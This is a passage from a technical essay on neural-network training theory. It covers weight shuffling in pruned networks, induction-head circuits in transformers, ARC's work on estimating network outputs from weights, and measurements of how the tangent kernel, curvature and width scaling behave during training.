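Shuffling also changes individual weights by a large amount, so the damage might come from the size of the disturbance. Frankle and colleagues checked this by adding Gaussian noise instead. At step 500, noise of more than about one standard deviation of the initial weights removed the whole benefit. Across all their experiments, the size of the disturbance correlated with accuracy at −0.67 for step 500 and −0.73 for step 2,000, so it accounts for roughly half the variation in accuracy. Some disturbances of similar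 size had very different effects, and they concluded that noise was not the whole explanation.

### What shuffling cannot rule out

The experiment is good evidence that individual weights stop being independent and identically distributed within a few hundred steps, but it does not show that the units stop being independent draws. Suppose every unit in a layer compares the first two of its four inputs, with incoming weights $(g, -g, 0, 0)$, where each unit has its own random $g$. The units are independent, and their covariance has a single learned direction. Shuffling the layer's entries scatters the values of $g$ and $-g$ among all four inputs, so the units no longer make this comparison.

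Shuffling a layer generally makes its covariance close to a multiple of the identity matrix. A network drawn exactly from the rainbow model, in which the units are random apart from a learned covariance, would therefore fail the test too. Frankle and colleagues also shuffled the incoming and outgoing weights of each unit separately and got the same result as for whole layers, but this destroys the covariance just as thoroughly.

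Another of their experiments fits the idea of a learned covariance quite well. They trained the network to recognise how far an image had been rotated, a task that requires no labels. After 40 passes through the data, the weights were as good a starting point for pruned networks as those from 1.25 passes (500 steps) of ordinary training. Training on random labels gave no benefit. So much of the early structure seems to reflect the statistics of the images, as it would if the layers were adapting to the directions in which their inputs vary most.

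### Circuits that span layers

Language models provide stronger evidence for particular arrangements. Researchers have found circuits in them, which are groups of components in different layers that together carry out an identifiable operation. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a sequence by copying what followed the current word earlier in the text.

A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a vector of $d$ numbers for each position. Every layer adds its output to this vector, which researchers call the residual stream. An attention head computes a query from the current position and a key from each earlier position, then copies information from the positions whose keys match the query. Suppose the text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches "Ada" again. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how two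 heads produce "Lovelace":

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head adds an encoding of "Ada" to the vector at "Lovelace".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "Ada". It matches the key at "Lovelace", because that key contains the encoding.
3. The induction head copies "Lovelace" into the current position, which makes it the likely next token.

The match requires a precise relation between weights. Let $x_A$ encode token $A$, and let $Mx_B$ be the encoding that the previous-token head adds after token $B$. A later head with $m$ dimensions computes the score

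$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} (q_i\cdot x_A)\,(k_i\cdot Mx_B),$$

where $q_i$ and $k_i$ are columns of its query and key matrices. Take standard Gaussian columns, perpendicular encodings of length 1, and an $M$ that preserves lengths and angles. If the $q_i$ and $k_i$ are independent, the terms have random signs and the score is of order $\sqrt{m}$, whether or not $A$ and $B$ are the same token. If instead $k_i = Mq_i$, every term is a square when the tokens match. With $m = 64$, as in GPT-2, a match then scores about 64, against about 8 in either direction for a mismatch. The key weights must therefore depend on the query weights and also on $M$, which comes from an earlier layer. Random layers have neither dependence.

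Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, looked for such dependence throughout seven models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. If one component writes to the residual stream through a matrix $W$ and a later one reads from it through a matrix $R$, their coupling is

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating either component at random leaves its singular values unchanged but destroys any alignment between the two, and the average of $C^2$ is then exactly $1/d$. Randomly initialised models sit at this chance level. In the trained models, 70 to 89 per cent of pairs of heads were far from it, some strongly coupled and others almost avoiding each other. In the Pythia models, the strongest couplings appeared within the first thousand training steps.

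These figures rule out independent layers, but not the rainbow model. If a layer's units all respond more strongly to the directions in which earlier layers write, many pairs will be coupled even if no two heads have a special relationship. Removing components gives better evidence for specific circuits. Wang used the strongest couplings to find the known induction circuits, without any information about what the heads do. Removing the group of heads that contained all five induction heads reduced one model's ability to copy from its context by 94.7 per cent. In six models, deleting two dimensions of the residual stream reduced this ability by 82 to 96 per cent.

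Other experiments compared induction heads with randomly chosen heads. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested the link between the layers by removing the previous-token heads instead. In Pythia 1B, this cut accuracy on a copying task from 4.05 per cent to zero, while removing random heads left it at 4.40 per cent. The result was less clear in another model, OLMoE, where removing random heads also cut accuracy, from 4.8 to 1.3 per cent. The starting accuracies were all low, so this evidence is weaker than that from the 2025 study.

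Induction heads are only part of how language models use context. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares them with function-vector heads, which represent the task that a set of examples demonstrates. Removing the function-vector heads hurt learning from a few examples more than removing the induction heads did. Removing the induction heads hurt the prediction of later tokens more, and the damage grew with the length of the text.

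### An experiment to separate the explanations

A random model could still include an induction head. If each pair $(q_i, k_i)$ is drawn from a joint Gaussian distribution in which $k_i$ equals $Mq_i$ plus some noise, almost any set of draws will produce a working head. Induction heads are a problem only for models that draw queries and keys independently, or draw every head in a layer from the same distribution. The disagreement is therefore about how much of this structure a random model has to specify in advance.

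A suitable experiment would scramble the units but leave their covariance alone. Let $W$ be a layer's weight matrix, with one row per unit, and replace it with $QW$, where $Q$ is a random rotation. Since $Q^\top Q$ is the identity,

$$(QW)^\top(QW) = W^\top W ,$$

so the covariance stays exactly the same, but each new unit is an arbitrary mixture of the old ones. Under the Gaussian rainbow model, $QW$ is as likely a draw as $W$. The next layer must then be rotated to fit the new activations, as in the resampling experiment of Guth and colleagues.

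This rotation could be applied to a fully trained network and compared with shuffling. Both operations typically change a layer by about $\sqrt{2}$ times the overall size of its weights, so the size of the change could not explain a difference in accuracy. If the rotated network's accuracy approached the original's as width increased, a learned covariance would be enough to explain it. If it stayed close to the shuffled network's, the particular units would matter. Frankle and colleagues did not run this control, and it would not work directly on their pruned networks because mixing the units would fill in the deleted connections. The resampling by Guth and colleagues came close to this control and kept most of the accuracy, but only in networks with fixed spatial filters.

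Separate covariances for queries and keys are not enough to capture a GPT-2 induction head. Rotating the head's 64 query and key dimensions together leaves every attention score unchanged, but rotating them independently at random preserves both covariances while lowering the score of a match to the level of a mismatch. An experiment would have to establish whether a joint covariance for each head is enough. It should measure copying as well as average error, because a circuit may affect only a small share of predictions.

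Recent work on individual neurons suggests that mixing them would also destroy structure. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire examined a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL. About 70 per cent had one main meaning, according to *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times, 2026). In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the model's neurons. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), quotes a preliminary estimate of about 90 per cent for the newer Qwen3-32B, but warns that the old and new figures are not directly comparable. Like the specialised units in image networks, such neurons are evidence against modelling each layer with a single Gaussian distribution. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that interpreting neurons one at a time can guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron that looks harmless may do something different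 in combination with others.

### The Alignment Research Center's bet

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, is trying to extend methods for random networks to trained ones. Its researchers want to use a network's weights to calculate how often it will do something dangerous, because such behaviour may be too rare to appear in tests.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) solves a simpler problem for random, fully connected networks. Given the weights of one particular network, its method estimates the network's average output over Gaussian inputs without running it. Most theories of random networks instead fix the inputs and average over the weights.

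The method summarizes the activations with cumulants, which it passes from layer to layer. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are covariances, and the rest measure departures from a Gaussian distribution. In a wide random network most of the higher cumulants are small, so the method can ignore those above some order $K$. At fixed depth, its mean squared error is then of order $1/n^K$, where $n$ is the width.

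For sufficiently precise estimates, the best version is about $n$ times as fast as sampling random inputs, where $n$ is the network's width. In ReLU networks 256 units wide, it was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight, it did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows at most as $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers, so the depth-to-width ratio matters here too. The method is especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would need, it estimated probabilities of about two in a million to within 30 per cent.

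Training undermines the method because it can make particular higher-order cumulants large, and these could be anywhere in the network. Suppose units $A$ and $B$ are independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and training has made a third unit compute their product. Any two of the three are uncorrelated, so a method that tracks only means and covariances might estimate that all three equal $+1$ one time in eight, when the correct answer is one in four.

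ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the programme to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and the inductive step would update the estimate after each step of training. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder. One idea is to give the method a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. The rainbow model's Gaussian is one such distribution, but when ARC published *Competing with sampling* (2025), it had no general method even for Gaussian weights. One problem there amounts to calculating how often a random input makes every unit in a layer positive. ARC believed it could do this when the covariance was a multiple of the identity plus one spike along the mean of the weights, but not for an arbitrary covariance.

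Some structured distribution always fits, because one could choose a distribution that produces the trained weights every time. The proposal is therefore meaningful only if the distribution's description is limited in size or easy to find. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is a critical series by a former ARC researcher. In a 2026 comment on it, someone who had recently returned to ARC wrote that a random network needs no explanation, while a structured one with a trillion parameters may need an explanation of roughly the same size. This claim is much weaker than the claim that a few learned directions per layer are enough. It also lends considerable support to the fourth view, since an explanation as large as the network may specify most of its particular arrangement.

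Later publications report no solution for trained networks. When ARC announced a public contest to improve its method, it said that even the first step was incomplete because the method breaks down as networks get deeper. According to jamesrahenry's blog post *Predicting a network without running*, the contest still uses random networks, now 32 layers deep. Mike Winer, a co-author of the May paper, writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem in which structure has to be identified and used. He adds that continued failure to solve simple examples would be a serious warning sign.

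In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who came back to lead ARC that year, says it is very likely that everything a network computes has a good explanation. But he thinks it more likely than not that finding the explanation is much harder than training the network. He estimates about a 10 per cent chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

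## How soon a network's initial kernel stops predicting its training

The first of the four views implies that a network's initial kernel predicts its training from start to finish, while the other three imply that the kernel changes. Measuring the kernel during training can show which is right, and several groups have done so since 2020, mostly in image classifiers.

### Measuring a moving kernel

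Take a fixed set of inputs and calculate the NTK for every pair of them at training time $t$. The values form a matrix $K_t$. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, compared the matrices at two times using the kernel distance

$$S(t,t') = 1 - \frac{\langle K_t, K_{t'}\rangle}{\|K_t\|\,\|K_{t'}\|},$$

where $\langle K_t, K_{t'}\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries and $\|K_t\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The formula treats each matrix as one long list of numbers and measures the angle between the lists. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. If every entry doubles, the distance is zero, even though training with the new kernel runs twice as fast.

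The kernel velocity is the distance between the kernels at two nearby times, divided by the time between them. Fort's group used a gap of 0.4 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.

A kernel might change a lot without becoming any better or worse at the task, so a third measure is based on performance. Researchers train the network normally until some time $\tau$, then replace it with its linear approximation around the current weights and train that approximation instead. Its final error on new images measures how good the kernel at time $\tau$ is. Setting $\tau = 0$ gives the initial kernel. If the kernel never changed, every choice of $\tau$ would lead to the same error.

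### The first few epochs

Fort and colleagues applied these measures to ResNet-20, trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The kernel velocity fell steeply in the first few epochs and then levelled off at a low value above zero. The same happened when they kept the learning rate constant, so the usual reductions in learning rate did not cause the slowdown.

The kernel improved just as quickly. With the kernel taken after three to four epochs, the linear model's error was at most a third of its error with the initial kernel. With the kernel taken after 30 to 90 epochs, it essentially matched a network trained normally for all 200. These results favor the linear model, because the researchers stopped its training when its test error was lowest. They found a similar pattern in other convolutional networks.

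The paper does not give a batch size. If training used 128 images per step, a common choice for this network, an epoch of 50,000 images would take 391 steps. Three to four epochs would be about 1,200 to 1,600 steps, and 30 to 90 epochs about 12,000 to 35,000, out of 78,000 in the full run. In *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) counted steps directly in standard image classifiers and put the end of the rapid phase at about step 2,000, which is consistent with this estimate. The rapid phase also includes the steps at which Frankle and colleagues found, in their shuffling tests, that the positions of individual weights already mattered.

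Early training also determines which region of low error the network ends up in. Fort and colleagues copied partly trained networks and trained each pair of copies on different random batches. When they made the copies in the first two or three epochs, the error rose along the straight line between the two sets of final weights, so the copies had settled in separate regions of low error. Copies made later ended in the same region, and the later they were made, the smaller the distance between their final kernels. Renumbering a layer's units leaves the tangent kernel unchanged, so a different ordering of units can't explain this distance. In a network of this size, the learned kernel therefore depends partly on the order of the early batches.

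After the rapid phase, the kernel keeps moving but doesn't go far. Zhou and colleagues measured its distance from reference points such as its position at step 4,000. The distance grew at first and then stayed nearly constant, whereas a kernel drifting steadily in one direction would have kept moving away. The late movement is still useful, since networks that switched to linear training later did better on new images, especially when the switch came after step 2,000. Zhou and colleagues also show one case in which the kernel kept changing without clear phases.

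The kernel's overall size, which the distance ignores, also changes. Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling Curves*, tracked the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues in networks trained on small image datasets. The sum rose throughout training, while the number of directions that contributed substantially to learning mostly fell.

### Small steps do not rescue the initial kernel

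The theorem of Lee and colleagues covers only small learning rates, and the ResNets used a large one, 0.1, so the initial kernel might have stayed accurate for longer with smaller steps. Fort and colleagues tested this by copying the network at various epochs and training each copy, still as a full nonlinear network, at a rate of 0.001, which they chose as the lowest rate at which training finished within 1,000 epochs. If large steps were the only reason the initial kernel failed, these copies should have performed about as well as the linear models that started from the same epochs.

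For copies made in the first few epochs, the slow networks reached lower errors than the linear models, so step size alone cannot explain why the early kernel fails. For later copies this difference disappeared, but ordinary training at the high learning rate still reached lower errors than either. This remaining gap lasted until epoch 30 to 90 and seems to come from the large steps.

Two further checks suggest that the linear approximation itself is poor early in training. Adding the second-order term of the Taylor expansion lowered the error, but the error still depended on the starting epoch in the same way. For a wide residual network, the researchers also put the weights found by linear training back into the original nonlinear network, but its accuracy did not improve.

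A learning rate of 0.001 with random batches is still some way from the continuous training that the theory describes. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, came closer by using every training image in each step, with a learning rate half the largest that would be stable if the kernel were fixed. Their convolutional networks learned to tell airplanes from frogs in 2,048 small images. The kernel still rotated away from its starting direction, generally more so in networks that were deeper relative to their width.

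This was true even in the ordered phase, where the initial kernel barely varies between random draws. Among networks with 256 channels, greater depth increased the rotation tenfold but barely changed that variation. Deep networks in this phase train slowly, and the extra steps may have contributed to the rotation. Even so, a kernel that varies little between draws can still change during training. In shallow, wide networks, the kernel kept roughly its original direction but changed in size by about as much as its initial value. A researcher could then use the initial kernel to predict the order in which such a network learns different patterns, but would get the speed wrong.

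### The lifetime of the initial kernel

Geiger and colleagues explain how long the initial kernel should last. Write $\alpha$ for their multiplier on top of the standard output scale, and measure time so that lazy training takes a time of order 1. The preactivations in the hidden layers then change at a rate of about $1/(\alpha\sqrt{n})$. They have changed by roughly their own size at

$$t_1 \sim \alpha\sqrt{n},$$

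and from then on the initial kernel is out of date.

If $\alpha\sqrt{n} = 100$, training finishes in about one per cent of that time and the kernel hardly changes. If $\alpha\sqrt{n} = 0.01$, the initial kernel stops predicting training long before the network has fitted its data. By then the units' contributions, which cancelled at the start, have lined up and made the raw output about $\sqrt{n}$ times larger. Multiplied by $\alpha$, the output is still only about one per cent as large as the targets.

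Their measurements support the argument. In networks with three hidden layers trained on images of clothes, the kernel's relative change depended on width and output scale only through $\alpha\sqrt{n}$. In the lazy regime the change was proportional to $1/(\alpha\sqrt{n})$, so at a fixed $\alpha$ it shrank with width as $1/\sqrt{n}$, more slowly than the $1/n$ that Lee and colleagues measured. In the feature-learning regime it was proportional to $(\alpha\sqrt{n})^{-1.3}$, which at $\alpha\sqrt{n} = 0.01$ is about 400 times the initial kernel, up to a constant factor. The boundary between the regimes lay where the change was about as large as the initial kernel.

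### Alignment before the loss falls

If the kernel can change before the network has learned much, a flat loss curve is no evidence that the initial kernel still applies. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, found an extreme case, which they call silent alignment. They measured how well the kernel matches the task by

$$A = \frac{y^\top K y}{\|K\|\,\|y\|^2},$$

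where $y$ is the vector of labels. This is the cosine similarity between $K$ and $yy^\top$, a kernel that puts all its strength into learning the labels. A kernel that treats 1,000 examples as unrelated has an alignment of about 0.03, and $yy^\top$ itself has an alignment of 1.

A two-layer linear network $f(x) = a^\top W x$ shows how this works. Suppose that the inputs are whitened, meaning rescaled to vary equally in all directions, and that the target is $s\,\beta\cdot x$ for some direction $\beta$ of length 1. The initial weights have a small scale $\sigma$, so the output is close to zero and the error is almost the whole target. The weights then follow

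$$\frac{da}{dt} \approx s\,W\beta, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} \approx s\,a\,\beta^\top .$$

Each layer's growth along $\beta$ speeds up the other's, so the weights in this direction grow exponentially while the rest stay the same. After a time of about $1/s$, the kernel has aligned with the target and is proportional to $x\cdot x' + (\beta\cdot x)(\beta\cdot x')$.

But the weights are still tiny, and the loss falls noticeably only after a time of about $\tfrac{1}{s}\log(s/\sigma^2)$. With $s = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, that is about nine times later. From then on, the kernel grows without changing direction. The trained network therefore computes almost the same function as a model trained from the start with the final kernel.

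Atanasov and colleagues observed the same sequence in a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones. The alignment settled at about time 50, but the loss did not start to fall until about time 300. The final kernel accurately predicted the network's outputs on new images, but the initial kernel did not.

Real images are not white, which weakens the effect. The kernel first turns towards $\Sigma\beta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the inputs. This favours the directions in which the inputs vary most, so the kernel has to turn again towards $\beta$ while the loss is falling. On CIFAR-10 images, the final kernel predicted the network less accurately without whitening than with it, but still much better than the initial kernel did. Silent alignment therefore depends on conditions that ordinary image classifiers do not meet exactly.

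In *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, Shan and Bordelon (2021) enlarged the initial kernel to the size of the final kernel and found that it still learned more slowly than the network, so its size alone does not explain why it fails. Their network had two hidden layers of 500 units and learned to separate odd digits from even ones. In networks with an output for each class, they also found that the part of the kernel for each output aligned with that output's class, whereas the NTK theory gives every output the same kernel at infinite width.

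### Rising curvature

The curvature of the loss provides a test of the fixed kernel that does not require the whole kernel matrix. For the squared error $L = \tfrac12\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)^2$, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights, called the Hessian, is

$$\nabla^2 L = J^\top J + \sum_i \big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,\nabla^2 f(x_i),$$

where each row of $J$ holds the gradient of the output for one example. The matrix $J^\top J$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $JJ^\top$, which is the NTK on the training data. In a model that is linear in its weights, the second term vanishes and $J$ never changes, so the curvature stays constant. In a real network the second term also vanishes once the errors reach zero, which makes the final curvature a direct measurement of the final kernel.

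In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, tends to rise throughout training. In a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6.

With larger steps, the sharpness stops rising at a limit. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$. When $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, this factor is below −1, and each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. At a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. The networks' sharpness hovered at or just above the limit, and the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer periods instead of diverging. Smaller steps allow the sharpness to rise further, which in this respect makes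 the initial kernel a worse predictor of training.

Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, whose curvature also depends on the predicted probabilities, so the sharpness can change even if the kernel does not. The matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs has a largest eigenvalue of $1/k$ when all $k$ classes are equally likely, and never more than $1/2$. With a fixed kernel and equal initial probabilities, the sharpness can therefore grow by at most a factor of $k/2$, which is 5 for CIFAR-10. A 350-fold increase is incompatible with a fixed kernel under either loss.

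A fall in sharpness is harder to interpret. Under cross-entropy, sharpness typically drops at the end of training because the predictions have become confident, but Cohen and colleagues found that the NTK's largest eigenvalue was still rising at that point. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), sharpness rises only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilise and the learning rate allows it to increase.

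### Accuracy of fixed kernels and trained networks

In lazy training, the initial kernel keeps predicting how the network learns. Networks trained this way are usually less accurate than those trained ordinarily, though the gap depends on the network and the data. Chizat and colleagues found gaps of about 30 percentage points in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, partly because the lazy versions failed to fit their training data. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) reports a smaller gap on CIFAR-10 for a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 512 units, which reached 53 per cent accuracy with ordinary training and 44 per cent with lazy training.

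Geiger and colleagues found that fully connected networks did better with lazy training, but this does not directly conflict with this result, because their version of CIFAR-10 had only two classes and 10,000 training images. Changing the data can also change which kind of training works better for the same type of network. Fully connected networks did better with lazy training on ordinary handwritten digits, but slightly better with feature learning when the researchers reduced each image to its ten main components.

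Small datasets probably favour the fixed kernel. In a related study of convolutional networks on handwritten digits, Geiger's group found that the error fell as $P^{-1/3}$ with lazy training and as $P^{-1/2}$ with feature learning, where $P$ is the number of training examples. At these rates, a hundred times more data would reduce the error by a factor of 4.6 with lazy training and by a factor of 10 with feature learning.

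A kernel method can perform about as well as the trained network if it uses the kernel from the end of training instead of the initial one. When Geiger and colleagues used this final kernel to learn the same task again, the error on new data was essentially the same as the network's. The fine-tuning results for language models also rely on a kernel that training has already shaped.

### What language models show

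Nobody appears to have published measurements of the tangent kernel during a language model's pretraining. Such measurements would require a lot of memory, since a single gradient of a model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and the kernel compares many such gradients. The finding that the initial kernel fails within a few epochs therefore comes mainly from experiments on small image classifiers. Many language models also see most of their data only once or a few times, so a threshold counted in epochs does not apply to them.

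Evidence from transformers trained on images is limited. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the kernel of a vision transformer for 800 epochs. The kernel changed sharply in the first 50 epochs and looked almost constant from epoch 219 on. This resembles the early change and later slowdown in the ResNets, but the measurement covered only ten training points.

*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) measures curvature in language models at a realistic scale. The method finds the smallest learning rate at which the next update would increase the loss, then divides 2 by that rate. This usually takes five or six forward passes and no second derivatives. In OLMo-2 7B, an openly released model trained on 4 trillion tokens, the curvature fell rapidly at first and then rose for the rest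 of pretraining.

This result is much weaker evidence against a fixed kernel than the VGG result. The learning rate fell for most of the run, which raised the stability limit and allowed the curvature to grow. The choice of loss also matters more here, because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. With 100,000 tokens, the limit of $k/2$ would allow a 50,000-fold increase in sharpness without any change in the kernel. The optimiser also affects which measure of curvature matters. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that, in a 130-million-parameter model trained with the Muon optimiser, one measure approached $2/\eta$ while the curvature relevant to the actual updates settled at a lower value.

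Measurements of the models' internal representations are more informative, because lazy training would leave these almost unchanged. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, examined saved versions of the OLMo-2 and Pythia models from different stages of pretraining. They recorded the final layer's activations at the last token of many texts and calculated the effective rank,

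$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the variance along the $i$-th main direction. Two directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 2, while a split of 90 to 10 per cent gives about 1.4.

The representations first collapsed onto a few directions while the learning rate was still warming up, which takes 2,000 steps in OLMo-2 7B. At this stage the models produced repetitive text that did not depend on the context. The effective rank of the representations then grew two- to threefold as the models learned the statistics of short word sequences, and later shrank as the models became better at using longer contexts. Intermediate layers went through the same three phases in models of different sizes from both families.

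Such large changes are hard to reconcile with lazy training from the random start. But the effective rank does not measure the tangent kernel, so it cannot show at which step the initial kernel would stop making useful predictions.

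## Whether large-width predictions hold longer in wider models

The representations of OLMo-2 and Pythia change during training, which is compatible with the feature-learning limit. Under that limit, networks of different widths scaled by the rules of μP should learn nearly the same function at the same pace, and wider networks should match each other more closely and for longer. Researchers can test this prediction without measuring a tangent kernel.

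### The same network at several widths

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained residual networks on images and transformers on text, mostly without repeating any data. The width at which the loss curve nearly matched that of the widest network depended on the task:

| Task | Network | Length of training | Sufficient width |
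|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million small images) | ResNet-18 | One pass | 128 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | Four passes, with heavily altered copies of the images | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | Transformer with 4 layers | One pass | About 4,000 |

Engineers already use such widths. GPT-3, for instance, is three times as wide as the largest of them.

The agreement extended beyond the loss. Wide networks of different widths gave the correct answer nearly the same score on a given test image or masked word throughout training. The hidden layers' kernels converged as width grew, and so did the transformers' attention matrices, which record how much each position in a text draws on every other. On CIFAR-5m, even the jumps in the loss that come from small batches and large learning rates matched across widths early in training.

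Yet these networks had moved away from their random start. Before training, a histogram of the preactivations in a layer was a bell curve, as the theory of random networks predicts. After training on CIFAR-5m, the histogram for the last block of the ResNet was clearly not Gaussian, but it had almost the same shape at every width. In the transformer, the preactivations stayed fairly Gaussian, though with a different mean and variance. The initialisation formulas would have been wrong in both cases, but measurements from one wide network would have predicted those from another quite well.

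The agreement also depends on μP. Vyas and colleagues compared it with the kernel scaling in a four-layer convolutional network, with settings that made both versions identical at width 128. Wider networks learned slightly faster with μP and soon approached a common limit, whereas with the kernel scaling they learned more slowly and their kernels aligned less with the task.

### Where narrower networks fall behind

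On CIFAR-5m, the agreement between widths lasted for the whole run. On ImageNet, on Wikitext-103 and in a GPT-2 model trained on 2.5 billion tokens of web text, the narrower networks matched the wider ones at first and later fell behind. Wider networks kept up for longer. This supports the idea that large-width predictions last longer in wider models, at least when they train for the same number of steps.

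Narrow networks do worse than wide ones mostly because of a systematic effect of width, and only partly because they vary more between random starts. Vyas and colleagues tested this by averaging the outputs of many networks with different starts, which removes the variation. Averaging helped, but a large ensemble of narrow networks still did worse than a single wide one.

They found a likely source in a simple case, a lazy three-layer network learning a quadratic function. The eigenvalues of its average tangent kernel, which set the learning speeds, hardly depended on width. But in narrower networks, more of the target lay in the components with small eigenvalues, which take longest to learn. The final kernels of the ResNets trained on CIFAR-5m differed across widths in the same way.

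The standard correction to the theory also fails to predict the size of the gap. Expansions around the mean-field limit predict that doubling the width should halve the excess loss. On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, the loss did approach a limit as a power of width, but the exponent differed between tasks and was far from the predicted value. The infinite-width limit can therefore describe very wide networks well even when the first correction to it fails in narrower ones.

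Training on repeated data weakened the agreement further. On 50,000 images with half the labels randomised, some ensembles of narrow networks outperformed ensembles of wider ones.

The length of training is a bigger problem for language models. Vyas and colleagues point out that they kept it fixed as width grew, whereas developers of language models often use a fixed number of tokens per parameter. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) observe in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* that under that rule, at a constant batch size, the number of steps grows with the number of parameters, roughly as the square of the width. A model four times as wide then trains for about 16 times as many steps. The limit would describe a larger share of its training only if the period of agreement grew by more than a factor of 16, and the experiments do not settle whether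 it does.

### How μP predicts the effect of an update

Engineers use μP mainly to transfer learning rates. They find the best learning rate on a narrow model and reuse it on a wide one, where a search would take too much compute. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) defines successful transfer as the best learning rate converging to a nonzero constant as width grows. μP relies on a prediction of how strongly each update changes a layer's output. *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) checked this prediction throughout training.

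Let $W$ be the weight matrix of a layer with $n$ inputs, and let the columns of $X$ be the input vectors in a batch. One training step changes the layer's output from $WX$ to $WX + \Delta W X$. The weight alignment and the update alignment are

$$\alpha_W = \frac{\|WX\|}{\|W\|\,\|X\|}, \qquad \alpha_\Delta = \frac{\|\Delta W X\|}{\|\Delta W\|\,\|X\|},$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Both lie between 0 and 1, and they are large when the rows of $W$ or $\Delta W$ point in similar directions to the inputs. The relative change in the output is then

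$$\frac{\|\Delta W X\|}{\|WX\|} = \frac{\alpha_\Delta}{\alpha_W}\cdot\frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\|W\|} .$$

The aim is to keep the left side the same at every width. An engineer can control the last factor through the learning rate, but has to predict the alignment ratio $\alpha_\Delta/\alpha_W$.

The derivation of μP bases its prediction on the start of training. Random weights are independent of the inputs, so $\alpha_W$ is about $1/\sqrt{n}$. With one example per batch and plain gradient descent, each unit's update is a multiple of the input vector, so $\alpha_\Delta$ is exactly 1. The ratio $\alpha_\Delta/\alpha_W$ is therefore about $\sqrt{n}$, or 11 at width 128 and 45 at width 2,048.

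The relative weight update has to shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$ to cancel this growth. Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate $\eta$, whatever the size of the gradient, and the initial weights are typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size. The relative update is therefore about $\eta\sqrt{n}$, so $\eta$ has to fall as $1/n$.

### The alignment ratio in language models

Kosson and colleagues trained language models with the LLaMA architecture at widths from 128 to 2,048. The largest had 1 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 billion tokens over 20,000 steps. The alignment ratio depended on width at the start, as μP assumes, but it soon fell to about 1. Halfway through training, it was close to 1 in every layer they measured, at both the smallest and the largest width. Under μP's assumptions, it should have been four times larger in the wider model.

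The ratio also dropped to about 1 without weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, so weight decay did not cause the fall. Residual networks trained on ImageNet behaved similarly. In the language models, the update alignment changed most, while in the residual networks the weight alignment also moved far from its initial value.

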